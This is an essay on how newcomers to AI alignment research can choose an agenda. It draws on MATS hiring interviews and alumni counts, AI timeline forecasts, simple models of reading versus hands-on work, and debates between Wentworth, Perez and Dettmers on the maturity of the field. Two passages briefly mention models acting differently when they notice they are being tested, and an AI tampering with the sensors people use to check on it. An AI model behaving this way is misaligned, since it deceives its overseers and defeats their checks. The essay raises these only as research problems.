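Nanda's success is weak evidence that committing to an agenda under uncertainty usually goes well. Someone equally able could have joined another small agenda at the same time, for equally good reasons, and seen it stay small. That person would have had far fewer opportunities and would be less likely to give interviews about the choice. Newcomers also can't repeat Nanda's timing, since hundreds of people now contribute to interpretability.

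He does think people can make good luck more likely by getting to know others in the field and accepting opportunities with little downside. Byrnes's grant, for example, came from an application that had already failed. A newcomer who spends months reading alone won't get the chances that come from publishing and applying for things.

### What employers wanted in 2024

Hiring managers also meet people who don't succeed, so their views are less affected by survivorship bias. Kidd's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* reports on 31 anonymous interviews that MATS held in the winter and spring of 2024. The interviewees included senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts, and each interview lasted 30 minutes to two hours.

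MATS used the interviews to describe three types of people. Connectors create new research agendas. Iterators are strong experimenters who develop an existing agenda. Amplifiers help other people do research, for example by managing projects.

Employers mostly wanted iterators, according to MATS. Safety teams at the largest AI companies wanted them more than amplifiers, and organisations with fewer than ten staff wanted them more than machine learning engineers. Organisations with ten to 30 staff wanted amplifiers most. Even for independent research, MATS ranked the need for iterators above the need for connectors.

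On these figures, a newcomer who wanted a job in 2024 should have learned to run experiments within an existing agenda. But the figures don't show that new agendas mattered less. MATS later observed that most organisations have one connector, the founder, and that everyone else iterates. An organisation could therefore depend entirely on its founder's idea and still have no vacancy for another connector.

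### What employers wanted in late 2025

MATS held another 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025, and published its conclusions in 2026. John Teichman conducted them all and wrote the report. MATS chose the organisations using its own knowledge of the field, and describes the results as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. The report also covers policy jobs, but those conclusions are based on fewer interviews.

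The field was mainly short of senior people who could supervise others. Many junior researchers were entering, but each senior researcher could mentor only a few of them well, so organisations preferred people who needed little supervision. When assessing candidates, they gave the most weight to having worked with them or to a strong recommendation from a researcher whose judgement they knew, ahead of publications and interviews.

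This favours staying with one project long enough for a mentor to judge a researcher's work. If Ines spends three months with one supervisor, that person can say much more about how she handles setbacks than four supervisors who each saw her for three weeks. MATS has an interest in this conclusion because its programme provides such references. But it also reported that some organisations found three months in programmes like its own often too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision.

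Employers also wanted people who could navigate large shared codebases and knew when code had to last. They considered research taste the most essential skill and the hardest to find. They also suggested giving researchers a broad view of the field, including which threat models are plausible and which agendas address them.

MATS also concluded that AI automation may raise the bar for newcomers. Some teams at leading AI companies said their working methods had "completely changed" in three years, and teams were starting to use AI agents that could build whole features. Senior engineers used these tools much better because they could recognise and correct badly designed code. Juniors often accepted code that someone then had to rewrite. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for purely technical work within two to five years.

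That claim is based on managers' impressions, not measurements of junior and senior staff. Nanda was more encouraging in 2025, saying that language models were lowering the barriers to entering a field because they were good at junior-level work. Both claims can be true. Ines can learn faster with these tools, but so can everyone competing with her, and an employer will compare her work with what a senior engineer can get from the tools alone.

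Employers still preferred iterators in late 2025, but a majority of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years. In a reply to a reader, MATS said AI companies wanted something closer to a mixture of the two, or at least iterators with extremely good taste. MATS hadn't formally checked how well its 2024 conclusions held up, and it expected the new ones to be right in direction but subject to change. Coding agents have improved since the interviews, so employers may already want different things.

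If these expectations are right, newcomers who learn only to carry out a mentor's instructions are learning a skill that may soon lose much of its value. Spending months reading instead wouldn't be better, because employers also want proof of independence. Ines would do better to join a mentor's project and ask to choose some of the experiments herself. She would practice making research decisions, and her mentor could tell an employer how good those decisions were.

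### What the alumni counts show

MATS has published several counts of what its alumni do afterwards, most recently in August 2026, in the announcement of its winter 2027 programme.

| Date | People covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Early to mid 2024 | 72 alumni of the first four programmes | 78% working on alignment, including 29% doing so independently |
| December 2024 | Participants in the spring 2024 extension | 61% working full-time on AI safety; 17% had not found employment |
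| 2025 | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | 80% working in AI safety or security |
| August 2026 | Alumni who graduated before 2026 | 75% working in AI safety or security |

By August 2026 MATS had 631 alumni, and 10% had co-founded active AI safety startups. The share working in safety or security was lower than the 80% MATS gave in 2025, but the newer figure includes an extra year of graduates, who had less time to find jobs, so the drop doesn't show that earlier alumni were leaving the field. The figures in MATS's review of its extension also describe people within about five months of finishing.

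For the earliest count, MATS got replies from 72 of the roughly 157 alumni it was studying (46%). About 56 of the 72 said they worked on alignment. If none of the non-respondents did, the true share was 36%, and if all of them did, it was 90%. The share was probably between these extremes, but people who have left the field have less reason to answer a survey about it.

Some alumni reported disappointing results. One had spent years applying for safety jobs that fitted their circumstances and had begun to doubt they could contribute much. Another said the programme had made them feel they didn't belong in the field, though they wondered whether that was useful to learn. A third would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS and wasn't sure that doing so was an improvement.

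Even a complete count wouldn't show how much MATS helped, because of selection bias. According to an unsigned analysis, apparently by MATS, about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers. The successful applicants were already strong candidates. If 75% of them end up in AI safety but 65% would have done so anyway, MATS added 10 people to the field for every 100 it accepted. If only 30% would have done so anyway, it added 45.

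In the 2024 alumni survey, 78% said their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without MATS. But "possibly" covers a wide range of likelihoods, and people can't easily judge what they would have done otherwise. The survey is better evidence of what alumni valued. Mentorship was the most valuable part or a significant part for 72%, and 82% said the same of their peers. One respondent gained most from a better picture of the whole field, which came from seminars, other mentors and conversations at parties. So at least one person surveyed the field while working in a mentor's stream.

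The counts are even less informative about early commitment. Nearly all of these people joined a mentor's stream, so they can't be compared with similar people who surveyed the field first. The counts also don't distinguish a graduate who stayed with the same agenda for three years from one who dropped it after a month, if both still work in AI safety. Neither count measures whether their research is useful.

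### What a better comparison would measure

Kidd has suggested comparing training programmes over the long term. Comparing their graduates directly would have the same selection problem, because a programme for independent thinkers admits different people from one for experienced coders.

One solution is to compare people who were nearly identical at the start. MATS mentors rank their applicants, so a study could estimate the effect of attending MATS by following the people just above and just below the cutoff for an offer. But to learn about early commitment, a programme would need to randomly assign half its fellows to start a mentor's project in the first week and the other half to spend a month on several agendas before choosing one.

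The researchers could then contact everyone after one, three and five years, including people who had left. They would record whether each person still worked in the field, how often they had changed agenda, and whether they now chose their own problems. They could also ask each person to explain how their work would make AI safer, and have judges mark the answers without knowing the person's group. Judges from several camps should score the research itself, and the researchers should report each camp's scores separately.

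The number of people needed is a serious obstacle. Suppose that 75% of one group and 65% of the other are still in the field after three years. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, each group needs about

7.84 × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.75 − 0.65)² ≈ 325 people.

That makes 650 in total, slightly more than all of MATS's alumni so far. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a programme of 120 fellows, its largest yet, so the study would need every fellow from more than five programmes of that size.

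Detecting effects on rare outcomes takes even larger groups. If surveying first doubled the share of people who start an important new agenda from 2% to 4%, a study would need about 1,140 people per group to detect the difference, by the same calculation. Advisers who want newcomers to survey first care especially about new agendas, so even a study several times the size of MATS could miss the benefit they expect.

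## How beliefs about AI timelines change the advice

How long people can reasonably spend choosing an agenda depends partly on their AI timelines, meaning their beliefs about how soon AGI will exist. Six months of reading takes up a quarter of the next two years, but only a fortieth of the next twenty. A five-year study of newcomers would also finish too late for anyone who expects AGI before 2030.

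### What the advisers assume

Most advisers don't tie their recommendations to a particular AI timeline. Neither Nanda's month of initial study nor Wentworth's few months of preparation is based on a forecast.

In *AGI safety career advice*, Ngo thought PhDs were long enough, and timelines short enough, that newcomers should make sure a supervisor would be excited about alignment-relevant work. But he gave no year for AGI, so readers can't tell how much their own timelines would have to differ from his for the advice to stop applying.

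In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd said that longer timelines would favour more careful serial research across the field, with each project building on earlier ones, because growing the field quickly is risky. Since summer 2022, MATS had instead been trying to "parallelize" the field by having many people work at the same time. He described its managers' timelines as "fairly short" but did not give a year either.

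Kidd's argument gives MATS a reason to train many people quickly, but it doesn't show how long each of them should spend choosing an agenda. If he came to expect AGI in 2060, he might admit fewer people and still want each one to start on a mentor's project in the first week.

A PhD is the longest commitment many newcomers consider. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, a post from March 2023, argues that personal fit matters more to that decision than the median timeline forecast. It accepts some reasons why very short timelines count against a PhD. If timelines are very short, something like today's leading systems is more likely to scale up to AGI, and those systems are harder to study in a university than in a company. Students also can't be sure of getting a topic relevant to alignment.

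### 80,000 Hours' advice in 2026

Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, did attach dates to his advice in an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in May 2026. He described three scenarios:

- AI companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows by about 2030.
- Bottlenecks such as slower growth in computing power delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s.
- Current methods run out and progress stalls, possibly for several decades.

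Todd said that the more time people have, the better it is to explore many options and build career capital, meaning skills and connections that make them more useful later.

Some people argue that everyone should plan for the shortest scenario, since the world would be least prepared for it and few people would be working on the problem, and that they can change plans if AGI turns out to be further away. Todd countered with the example of a student who may not graduate before 2029. He thought someone who had spent ten years rising through a government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. He therefore suggested that younger people generally aim at the medium scenario, while established people, who have less to gain from more training, can focus on the short one.

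Todd described the best year to aim for as the point where a person's rising ability to help crosses the falling value of that help. More precisely, impact peaks when ability is growing at the same percentage rate as its value is falling. Suppose a year of training would raise Ines's ability by 60% and a second year would raise it by another 40%, while the value of any given level of ability falls by 30% a year. After one year, her impact would be 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 times what it is now. After two, it would be 1.12 × 1.4 × 0.7 ≈ 1.10 times, so she should stop training after the first year.

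Safety research may not lose value as AGI approaches. In an online exchange about careers, one person expected it to be much more valuable shortly before AGI, and so advised newcomers to build skills first. Another replied that AI companies would have no time by then to develop new tools. A third pointed out that better AI models make alignment methods easier to test but also start doing the research themselves. The value of human research could therefore rise for several years and then drop quickly. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, Todd encourages people to ask when their own impact will peak instead of when AGI will arrive.

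For people who want to enter the field now, Todd recommended a plan that can take about three months. They take a crash course on the main problems, proposed solutions and views on timelines. Then they choose a broad kind of work, talk to as many people in it as they can and apply for jobs and fellowships. If they have time, they also complete a project to show employers. He advised those who get no offers to spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere.

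Even this urgent plan begins with a survey, though one that takes weeks rather than months. But Todd was advising people on all kinds of AI careers, including operations and policy, so his survey would help Ines more with deciding whether to do research than with choosing between interpretability and debate.

### Kidd's credence method

Kidd had noticed many people entering the field, adopting short timelines and dropping everything to work on agendas that might pay off soon. He thought many of them lacked the experience to contribute much in that time. In *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, which he wrote in half an hour after a few hours' thought, he suggested a way for them to choose a plan:

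1. Write down a credence (a subjective probability) for AGI arriving in 2027, 2032 and 2042.
2. Make the plan that would be best if each of those years were certain.
3. Estimate how much each plan would reduce the chance of catastrophe in the year it was made for.
4. Multiply each estimate by the credence for that year, and work towards the plan with the highest result.

Kidd chose those years as a reasonable default and told readers they could use others. The "argmax" in his title means the option with the largest value, and he put "~", meaning "approximately", before it because he thought people might want to blend the plans.

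Suppose Ines gives 2027, 2032 and 2042 credences of 40%, 35% and 25%. If she planned for 2027, she would join a mentor's project immediately. For 2032, she would spend two years in a software job and then join a training programme, and for 2042 she would do a PhD. The table shows how much good she expects from each plan in each case, in arbitrary units.

| Plan | AGI in 2027 | AGI in 2032 | AGI in 2042 |
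|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor's project now | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Software job, then training | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| PhD | 0 | 1 | 8 |

Kidd's method counts each plan's value only in the year it is meant for. That gives 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for the mentor's project, 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 for the software job and 0.25 × 8 = 2 for the PhD, so by this method Ines should do the PhD. But she won't know which year is right, and each plan would also have some effect in the other two. If she counts those effects, the mentor's project is worth 1.6, the software job 2.9 and the PhD 2.35. The software job scores highest because it does fairly well in two of the three cases.

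Blending the plans partly fixes this. Kidd noted that some research suited to short timelines also prepares people for longer ones, and that people who dislike risk might prefer a plan with some benefit under every timeline. A commenter proposed comparing policies, such as following one strategy until 2027 and switching to another if AGI hasn't arrived by then.

Another commenter pointed out that a plan also affects how good the next estimates will be. If Ines spends a month on an interpretability project, she can replace her guess about her own ability with some evidence. She would learn much less about her ability from a month in a software job. Because the method treats each year as certain, it assigns no value to this information and so undervalues the short trials that Nanda recommends.

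The estimates of impact may be a bigger problem than the credences. One commenter made two points that favour starting sooner. The first was that people overestimate how many years they need before they can contribute. The commenter said a few had done useful work within their first year, though most of them had a background in machine learning. The second was that the field would probably keep growing, which would make an additional researcher less valuable later.

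Kidd also warned people against adjusting their credences to justify a plan they already prefer. A commenter, however, observed that people's timelines kept getting shorter and advised newcomers to allow for this. If Ines expects that by next summer she will forecast AGI two years earlier than she does today, she should change her forecast now.

Another commenter decided how long to explore with a rule from a puzzle in which someone sees candidates one at a time and can't return to any they have rejected. To have the best chance of getting the best candidate, they should reject roughly the first 37% (1/*e*) and then take the next one that beats all of those. The commenter expected AGI in about 15 years, which allowed five or six years of exploring. Counting their earlier software job as exploration cut the remaining time to about three years, and counting their degree as well cut it to less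 than one.

The answer therefore depends heavily on when exploring began. The puzzle also fits research poorly, because Ines could return to interpretability after trying debate, and she would lose research time while she explored.

### A student's calculation

In 2026 a first-year university student posted a calculation that strongly favours slow preparation. The student compared "sprinting" into technical alignment research with staying at university, building foundations and perhaps helping the field to grow. Sprinting produces 5 units of impact if timelines are short and 2 if they are medium. Slow preparation produces nothing if timelines are short and 50 if they are medium. With equal credence in each, the expected values are

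0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5 for sprinting, and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 50 = 25 for preparing.

If *p* is the probability of short timelines, sprinting is better only when 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 50(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 91%. The student thought that anyone this confident about such an uncertain question should be concerned.

The student admitted inventing the numbers, and the result depends mostly on the 50 units assigned to preparation under medium timelines. If preparation would yield only 10, sprinting wins when the probability of short timelines is above 62%. The sprinter also gets less done under medium timelines than under short ones, despite having more years, because the student assumed that sprinting would use up people's savings and leave them without deep foundations. Nanda's view that people learn faster by doing research implies that the sprinter would achieve much more under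 medium timelines. If the sprinter would achieve 40 units there, against 50 for someone who prepared, the threshold is 67%.

The example also leaves "short" undefined. Someone may think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 95% chance by 2031. That person should prepare if "short" means by the end of 2027 and sprint if it means by 2031. A reader raised a different objection, that the people they had seen make a real impact were drawn to their subject and hadn't chosen it through a calculation.

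### When reading first pays off

The student compared careers. A smaller model can compare six months of reading with six months of research. Suppose Ines has *T* months in which her work can make a difference, and that she produces one unit of useful research per month without any preparation. Six months of reading raises her later output to 1.2 units a month. Reading first is better than never reading if

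1.2(*T* − 6) > *T*, which means that *T* > 36.

This comparison is too generous to reading, because it assumes that she learns nothing from research. Suppose instead that her first six months of hands-on work produce six units and raise her later output to 1.1. Reading first now wins only if

1.2(*T* − 6) > 6 + 1.1(*T* − 6), which means that *T* > 66.

She would need five and a half years. More generally, if reading raises later output by *r* and hands-on work raises it by *h*, reading first produces more in total when *T* > 6 + 6/(*r* − *h*). If hands-on work teaches as much as reading, both people have the same later output, and the one who started immediately stays six units ahead, so reading first never produces more.

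| Months available | Never reads, learns nothing | Reads for six months first | Starts hands-on and learns from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 7.2 | 12.6 |
| 36 | 36 | 36 | 39 |
| 66 | 66 | 72 | 72 |
| 120 | 120 | 136.8 | 131.4 |
| 280 | 280 | 328.8 | 307.4 |

Ines would lose much more by wrongly reading first than by wrongly starting immediately. If she reads first and has only a year, she loses 43% of what she could have produced. If she starts immediately and has more than 23 years, she loses about 7%, and she could still stop to read later.

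Uncertainty about timelines doesn't always favour starting, though. As long as *T* is at least six months, expected output in the model depends only on the average of *T*. If Ines thinks she has a 50% chance of having 14 months and a 50% chance of having 120, her average is 67 months, and reading first is very slightly better. The longer case counts for more because it contains more working months. This assumes that a month of research is equally valuable in both cases. If research matters more when AGI is close, the case for starting is stronger.

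Switching agendas also has a cost. Suppose that someone who starts without a survey is more likely to pick an agenda they later leave, and that this costs them *c* months on average. If a survey would prevent the loss completely, reading first wins when

1.2(*T* − 6) > 6 + 1.1(*T* − 6 − *c*), which means that *T* > 66 − 11*c*.

With a 50% chance of a switch that wastes four months, *c* is 2 and the threshold falls from 66 months to 44. Even if hands-on work teaches as much as reading, a survey is worthwhile when it saves more than five months of switching, however long Ines has. But beginners' surveys are unlikely to prevent every bad choice, and abandoning one of the one-week projects that Nanda recommends wastes little time.

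The 20% gain from reading is the least certain number in the model. It is probably too high if it refers to speed, since reading doesn't teach people to debug code. It could be far too low if reading leads Ines to a much more important problem. If reading doubles the value of all her later work, reading first is better whenever she has more than about 13 months. People who think most agendas are nearly useless could therefore recommend reading first even if they expect short timelines, as long as they believe a beginner can identify the useful agendas.

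### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Forecasts for advanced AI now differ by more than 20 years. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares several, including one from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest figures from the AI Futures Project, which published the "AI 2027" scenario. Late in November, Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg, a cofounder of Google DeepMind, had changed his forecast.

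| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | AI that beats top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost | Median of 2050 |
| *State of AI Report 2026* | October 2026 | AGI, without a definition | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | "Superhuman AI researcher" | Likely in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown |
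| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | AGI | 65% by 2028, up from 50% |

These forecasters aren't all predicting the same thing. The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI researchers will become superhuman, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely entirely on them than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. For a newcomer to alignment, that date may matter more than the arrival of AGI, because human researchers could have much less to contribute afterwards. The panel's definition also includes a limit on cost, which could make its forecast date later.

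The panel answered before the latest evidence on AI research, and it may also have been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had expected much less progress than happened. AI experts came closer but also expected too little, as did Todd himself. AI company leaders expected slightly too much. Eighteen months is a short test, though, and people who were right about that period could still be wrong about how soon AI will do whole jobs.

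The shortest forecasts have changed quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter and that they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher had shifted from about 2030 to 2027, according to *Quickly, There's No Time*, a November commentary.

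Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. In August, even their most aggressive forecasting model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

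If one report can move a specialist's forecast by three years, Ines shouldn't make a plan that works only for one date. *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. It argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or has no fallback in case the AI arrives later.

In the reading model, someone who expects their work to stop mattering at the end of 2027 should clearly start now, and someone who trusts the panel's median should read first if reading teaches more. If Ines gives each view a 50% chance, her average is about 145 months, which favours reading first by a few per cent. But reading first would risk a large loss if timelines are short for a small gain if they are long, so anyone who dislikes risk, or thinks research matters more when AGI is close, should still start now.

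### What AI agents change

Newcomers also need to ask which parts of research people will still do. Kidd expected mentors to value strategy more as AI takes over experiments. Kidd also thought the number of people creating new agendas might surge, because AI agents would make their theoretical ideas easier to test.

METR's findings give this some support. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that humans remained in control of Anthropic's research and used AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and noted, in a statement quoted in ETV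 Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that METR found AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

If agents do more of the execution, the reading model changes. Suppose that after the first six months they double the output of every researcher. The six units Ines gives up by reading are now small compared with what she can produce later, and reading first wins when

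2 × 1.2(*T* − 6) > 6 + 2 × 1.1(*T* − 6), which means that *T* > 36.

The threshold was 66 months without the agents, but it falls to 18 months if they multiply output by five. So automation makes investing in judgement early more valuable, provided people still have time to use that judgement.

But faster AI research may also reduce that time. Agents that multiply Ines's output by five could bring forward the date when she has nothing to add. They would also help her learn from hands-on work, because running a month's experiments in a week would give her more chances to see which ideas fail. That raises *h* in the model, and once hands-on work teaches as much as reading, faster output no longer favors reading.

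Kidd's guess also assumes that judgement stays scarce. Lifland and colleagues treat research taste as central to forecasting a superhuman AI researcher. When they adjusted their model to fit METR's estimates, AI's taste in September 2026 typically matched a median researcher's. This is a modelled result, but if it is even roughly right, a beginner who has read for six months probably has worse taste than the AI. Ines would need exceptional judgement to stay useful for long, and six months of reading is unlikely to provide it.

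Todd gave a reason to keep learning to execute. He told 80,000 Hours that as AI automates part of a job, the remaining part becomes the bottleneck and so becomes more valuable. Engineers with many agents were busier than before because they had to review so much code. A newcomer who has only read about experiments would struggle to do the equivalent in alignment, such as noticing that an agent has measured the wrong thing. Employers told MATS that experienced engineers got more from these tools than juniors did.

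METR's report is also weaker evidence than its headline suggests. It estimated an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered those polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae. The index behind the main estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could overstate progress on research as a whole, which includes tasks as hard to check as choosing an alignment problem.

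The strongest evidence against fast automation comes from data on how other companies use AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks, while real work at OpenAI and Google is much messier. It reports that from June to October, the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario or extrapolations from METR's benchmarks implied.

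This doesn't directly contradict METR's findings about Anthropic, which has not released comparable data. Models could improve twice as fast on well-defined tasks while remaining unreliable on long, messy ones. If that continues, newcomers who can design and debug experiments will stay useful for longer than the shortest forecasts imply, and will have more time to learn which experiments are worth running.

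## How beliefs about the maturity of the field change the advice

AI timelines affect how long newcomers can spend choosing an agenda, but not whether any existing agenda is good enough to join. Wentworth doubts that most are, while Perez thinks some are promising and need more people working on them. Their advice differs largely because they disagree about how mature the field is.

### Optics before Newton

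The philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that a mature science has a paradigm, a shared set of concepts, methods and model solutions. Physicists who share a paradigm can work on detailed problems about light without first arguing about what light is.

Before Newton, people who studied light had no paradigm. Some thought that objects gave off particles, others that objects changed the medium between themselves and the eye, and others that the eye also sent something out. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth quotes Kuhn's description of the result, which was that each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. Writers could choose which experiments to discuss because there was no standard set that everyone had to explain. They argued with rival schools as much as they studied nature.

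A student in a mature science can start on a supervisor's problem fairly safely. The supervisor may misjudge how hard it is, but most of the field would recognise a solution. A student of optics before Newton couldn't count on that, because choosing a teacher also meant choosing a theory of light.

Alignment resembles early optics in that researchers often consider each other's agendas useless, and Benson-Tilsen thinks nobody is close to knowing how to find a solution. The comparison isn't exact, because interpretability and oversight researchers study the same language models and share many machine learning methods, even when they disagree about what would make advanced AI safe.

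### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth's case for independent research has four steps:

1. Researchers don't yet have the right way to think about alignment, which is largely a problem that hasn't happened yet, in technology that nobody has invented yet.
2. The ways of thinking they do have probably aren't enough, so somebody must find new ones.
3. People who are committed to the strategies of senior researchers or organisations are badly placed to do this.
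4. The field therefore needs people who form their own picture of the problem, and newcomers with the right background should try to be among them.

Wentworth wrote this in 2021, and the first step of his argument has become weaker since. Researchers can now study some of the behaviour that people could once only speculate about, such as models acting differently when they notice they are being tested. He could answer that the systems that matter most still don't exist, and that methods that work on today's models may fail on those systems.

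The third step is a claim about psychology, and he offers no evidence for it. People who know an agenda well may also be the first to see where it fails. Nanda, for example, gave up on reverse-engineering whole models after years of working on it.

The field may need new ways of thinking that a particular newcomer can't supply. Wentworth limited his advice to people with a strong technical background, and the example of Refine's five participants shows that the task is hard even for people who apply to do it.

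He also warned that working independently takes a lot of effort when a field has no paradigm. Researchers have to explain their concepts, tools and strategy to people who share none of them. Someone who joins a mentor's agenda avoids most of this work, because the mentor has already done it.

### Wentworth's view in 2024

In 2021, Wentworth hoped alignment would develop a paradigm and then progress much faster. In December 2024, he wrote in *The Field of AI Alignment* that this hope was "basically dead". He thought a partial paradigm had formed around the wrong problems. He compared most researchers to a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

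He explained this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check its answers. She correctly realises she is getting nowhere and leaves for policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate and produces some small results. He feels he is making progress, funders can see it too, and he stays.

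Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and 5 in the hard group and 30 in the easy group soon have something to show a funder. If only those 35 people stay, 86% of them will be working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter. Wentworth acknowledges that the easy problems might be the right ones to work on, but he thinks they mostly aren't and refers readers to other posts for that argument.

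He thought newcomers also avoid hard problems of their own accord. A third imaginary researcher, Carol, notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders whether she could solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she justifies the choice, perhaps by saying that her work will help with weaker AI systems, which can then solve the harder problem.

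Carol's reason might be a good one, though, since Alice faced the hard problem honestly and contributed nothing to it. One reviewer of Wentworth's post thought that much of what he criticised was sensible prioritisation, because researchers should consider whether they can make progress. The reviewer added that most work in many fields is poor and a few people do good work anyway. Another reviewer found the description of Carol insightful, but thought people with good enough taste could do great alignment research by following their curiosity, without trying to solve the whole problem.

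Wentworth's remedy was also meant for different people. He now thought that progress on the hardest problems took roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, though not necessarily the degree. He had tried training people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He wanted to recruit physicists and have them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

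This is discouraging for Ines, who has a first degree in physics. In 2021 he might have told her to try working on the problem, but in 2024 he would probably have told her to study for several more years first. If the shortest forecasts are right, she doesn't have that long. And if he is right about the ability required, a few months of surveying wouldn't prepare her to find a new approach either.

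A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* suggested another reason why so few people work on the foundations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which pioneered agent foundations, had essentially declared defeat, and many people concluded that anything similar was doomed. If so, a newcomer who judges agendas by how many researchers work on them would be relying partly on one organisation's pessimism.

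### Ideas or execution

In an April 2024 comment on his interview about choosing projects, Perez guessed that the disagreement came partly from different views on whether alignment is idea-limited (short of good directions) or execution-limited (short of people to carry out the directions it has).

Perez leaned towards execution. In the interview, he said that people had often discussed an area for some time without running an experiment. In the comment, he added that someone who works quickly and well can sometimes double the amount of good work on an agenda. But he said his approach was wrong for people who don't find existing agendas promising, or who think those agendas already get more work than they deserve.

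Perez accepts much of Wentworth's reasoning, including that if the existing agendas are bad, joining one and working hard won't help. They disagree about whether the agendas are bad, and watching a beginner run experiments for a month won't settle that.

The field could also lack ideas on some problems and execution on others. Researchers may have several untested ways to monitor today's models but no good idea for aligning a system far more capable than people. Ines would then need to know which problem she was trying to solve before the distinction could help her.

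### Dettmers on who deserves the credit

Perez recommended a framework from Tim Dettmers, a machine learning researcher, for deciding whether to work on ideas or execution. Dettmers (2017) wrote about it after a dispute with his former adviser, who believed credit for deep learning belonged to whoever had published an idea first. Dettmers instead asked how to divide credit for the effect an idea had on the world.

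Dettmers imagined three people. The first had thought of everything in deep learning but could explain it to only one other person. That second person had no ideas of their own but explained the first person's ideas to everybody. The third could neither invent nor explain ideas, but was the only one who could make them work. If any of the three were missing, the ideas would have no practical effect, so he gave ideas, communication and implementation a third of the credit each.

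People who do the same kind of work then share its third. If one person has all the ideas and 1,000 people implement them equally well, the first gets 1/3 of the credit and each implementer gets 1/3,000. With *n* equal contributors to one kind of work, each gets

1 / (3*n*).

On this account, newcomers should do the work that the fewest people in the field are doing. If 20 people set directions in alignment and 500 carry them out, the average person setting directions gets about 1.7% of the credit, while the average person carrying them out gets about 0.07%, or 1/25 as much.

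But Ines wouldn't be average at either. If she is half as good as the average person at carrying out experiments, she gets about 0.03% for it. To get as much for setting directions, her ideas would have to be 2% as good as those of the average person setting them. A beginner's ideas could easily be worse than that, since most of them may be worth nothing. So beginners could have a reason to execute first even in a field where very few people set directions.

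Another problem with using credit to choose a career is that it divides up what has already happened, while Ines wants to know what would change if she joined. The two approaches agree if the field's impact is the product of its ideas, communication and implementation, because a 1% increase in any of them then raises the total by 1%. But if the ideas are worthless, the product is zero and no amount of implementation changes it, which is close to what Wentworth fears.

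Dettmers also considered people who connect others. In one example, an inventor can reach only one colleague. That colleague has no ideas and can reach only one other person, who explains the inventor's ideas to the world. Dettmers divided the credit using PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which gave the colleague 43%, the inventor 34% and the explainer 23%. The exact shares depend on his choice of method, but a newcomer could do what the colleague does. The areas that Perez says people discuss without testing need someone to turn the discussion into an experiment, which takes some understanding of the ideas and some skill at running experiments.

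AI agents may change the advice by making experiments easier to run. If so, the ability to turn a vague idea into a good test could stay scarce for longer than the ability to run the test.

### When reading pays

Some alignment topics have much more earlier work than others, which is partly why Perez has changed his mind about reading before starting a project. At first he would spend a month reading and thinking about what to work on. Later he decided that much of the literature had little to do with alignment, and that his own projects were different enough that he could start without reading it. By 2024 he thought whether to read first depended on the topic.

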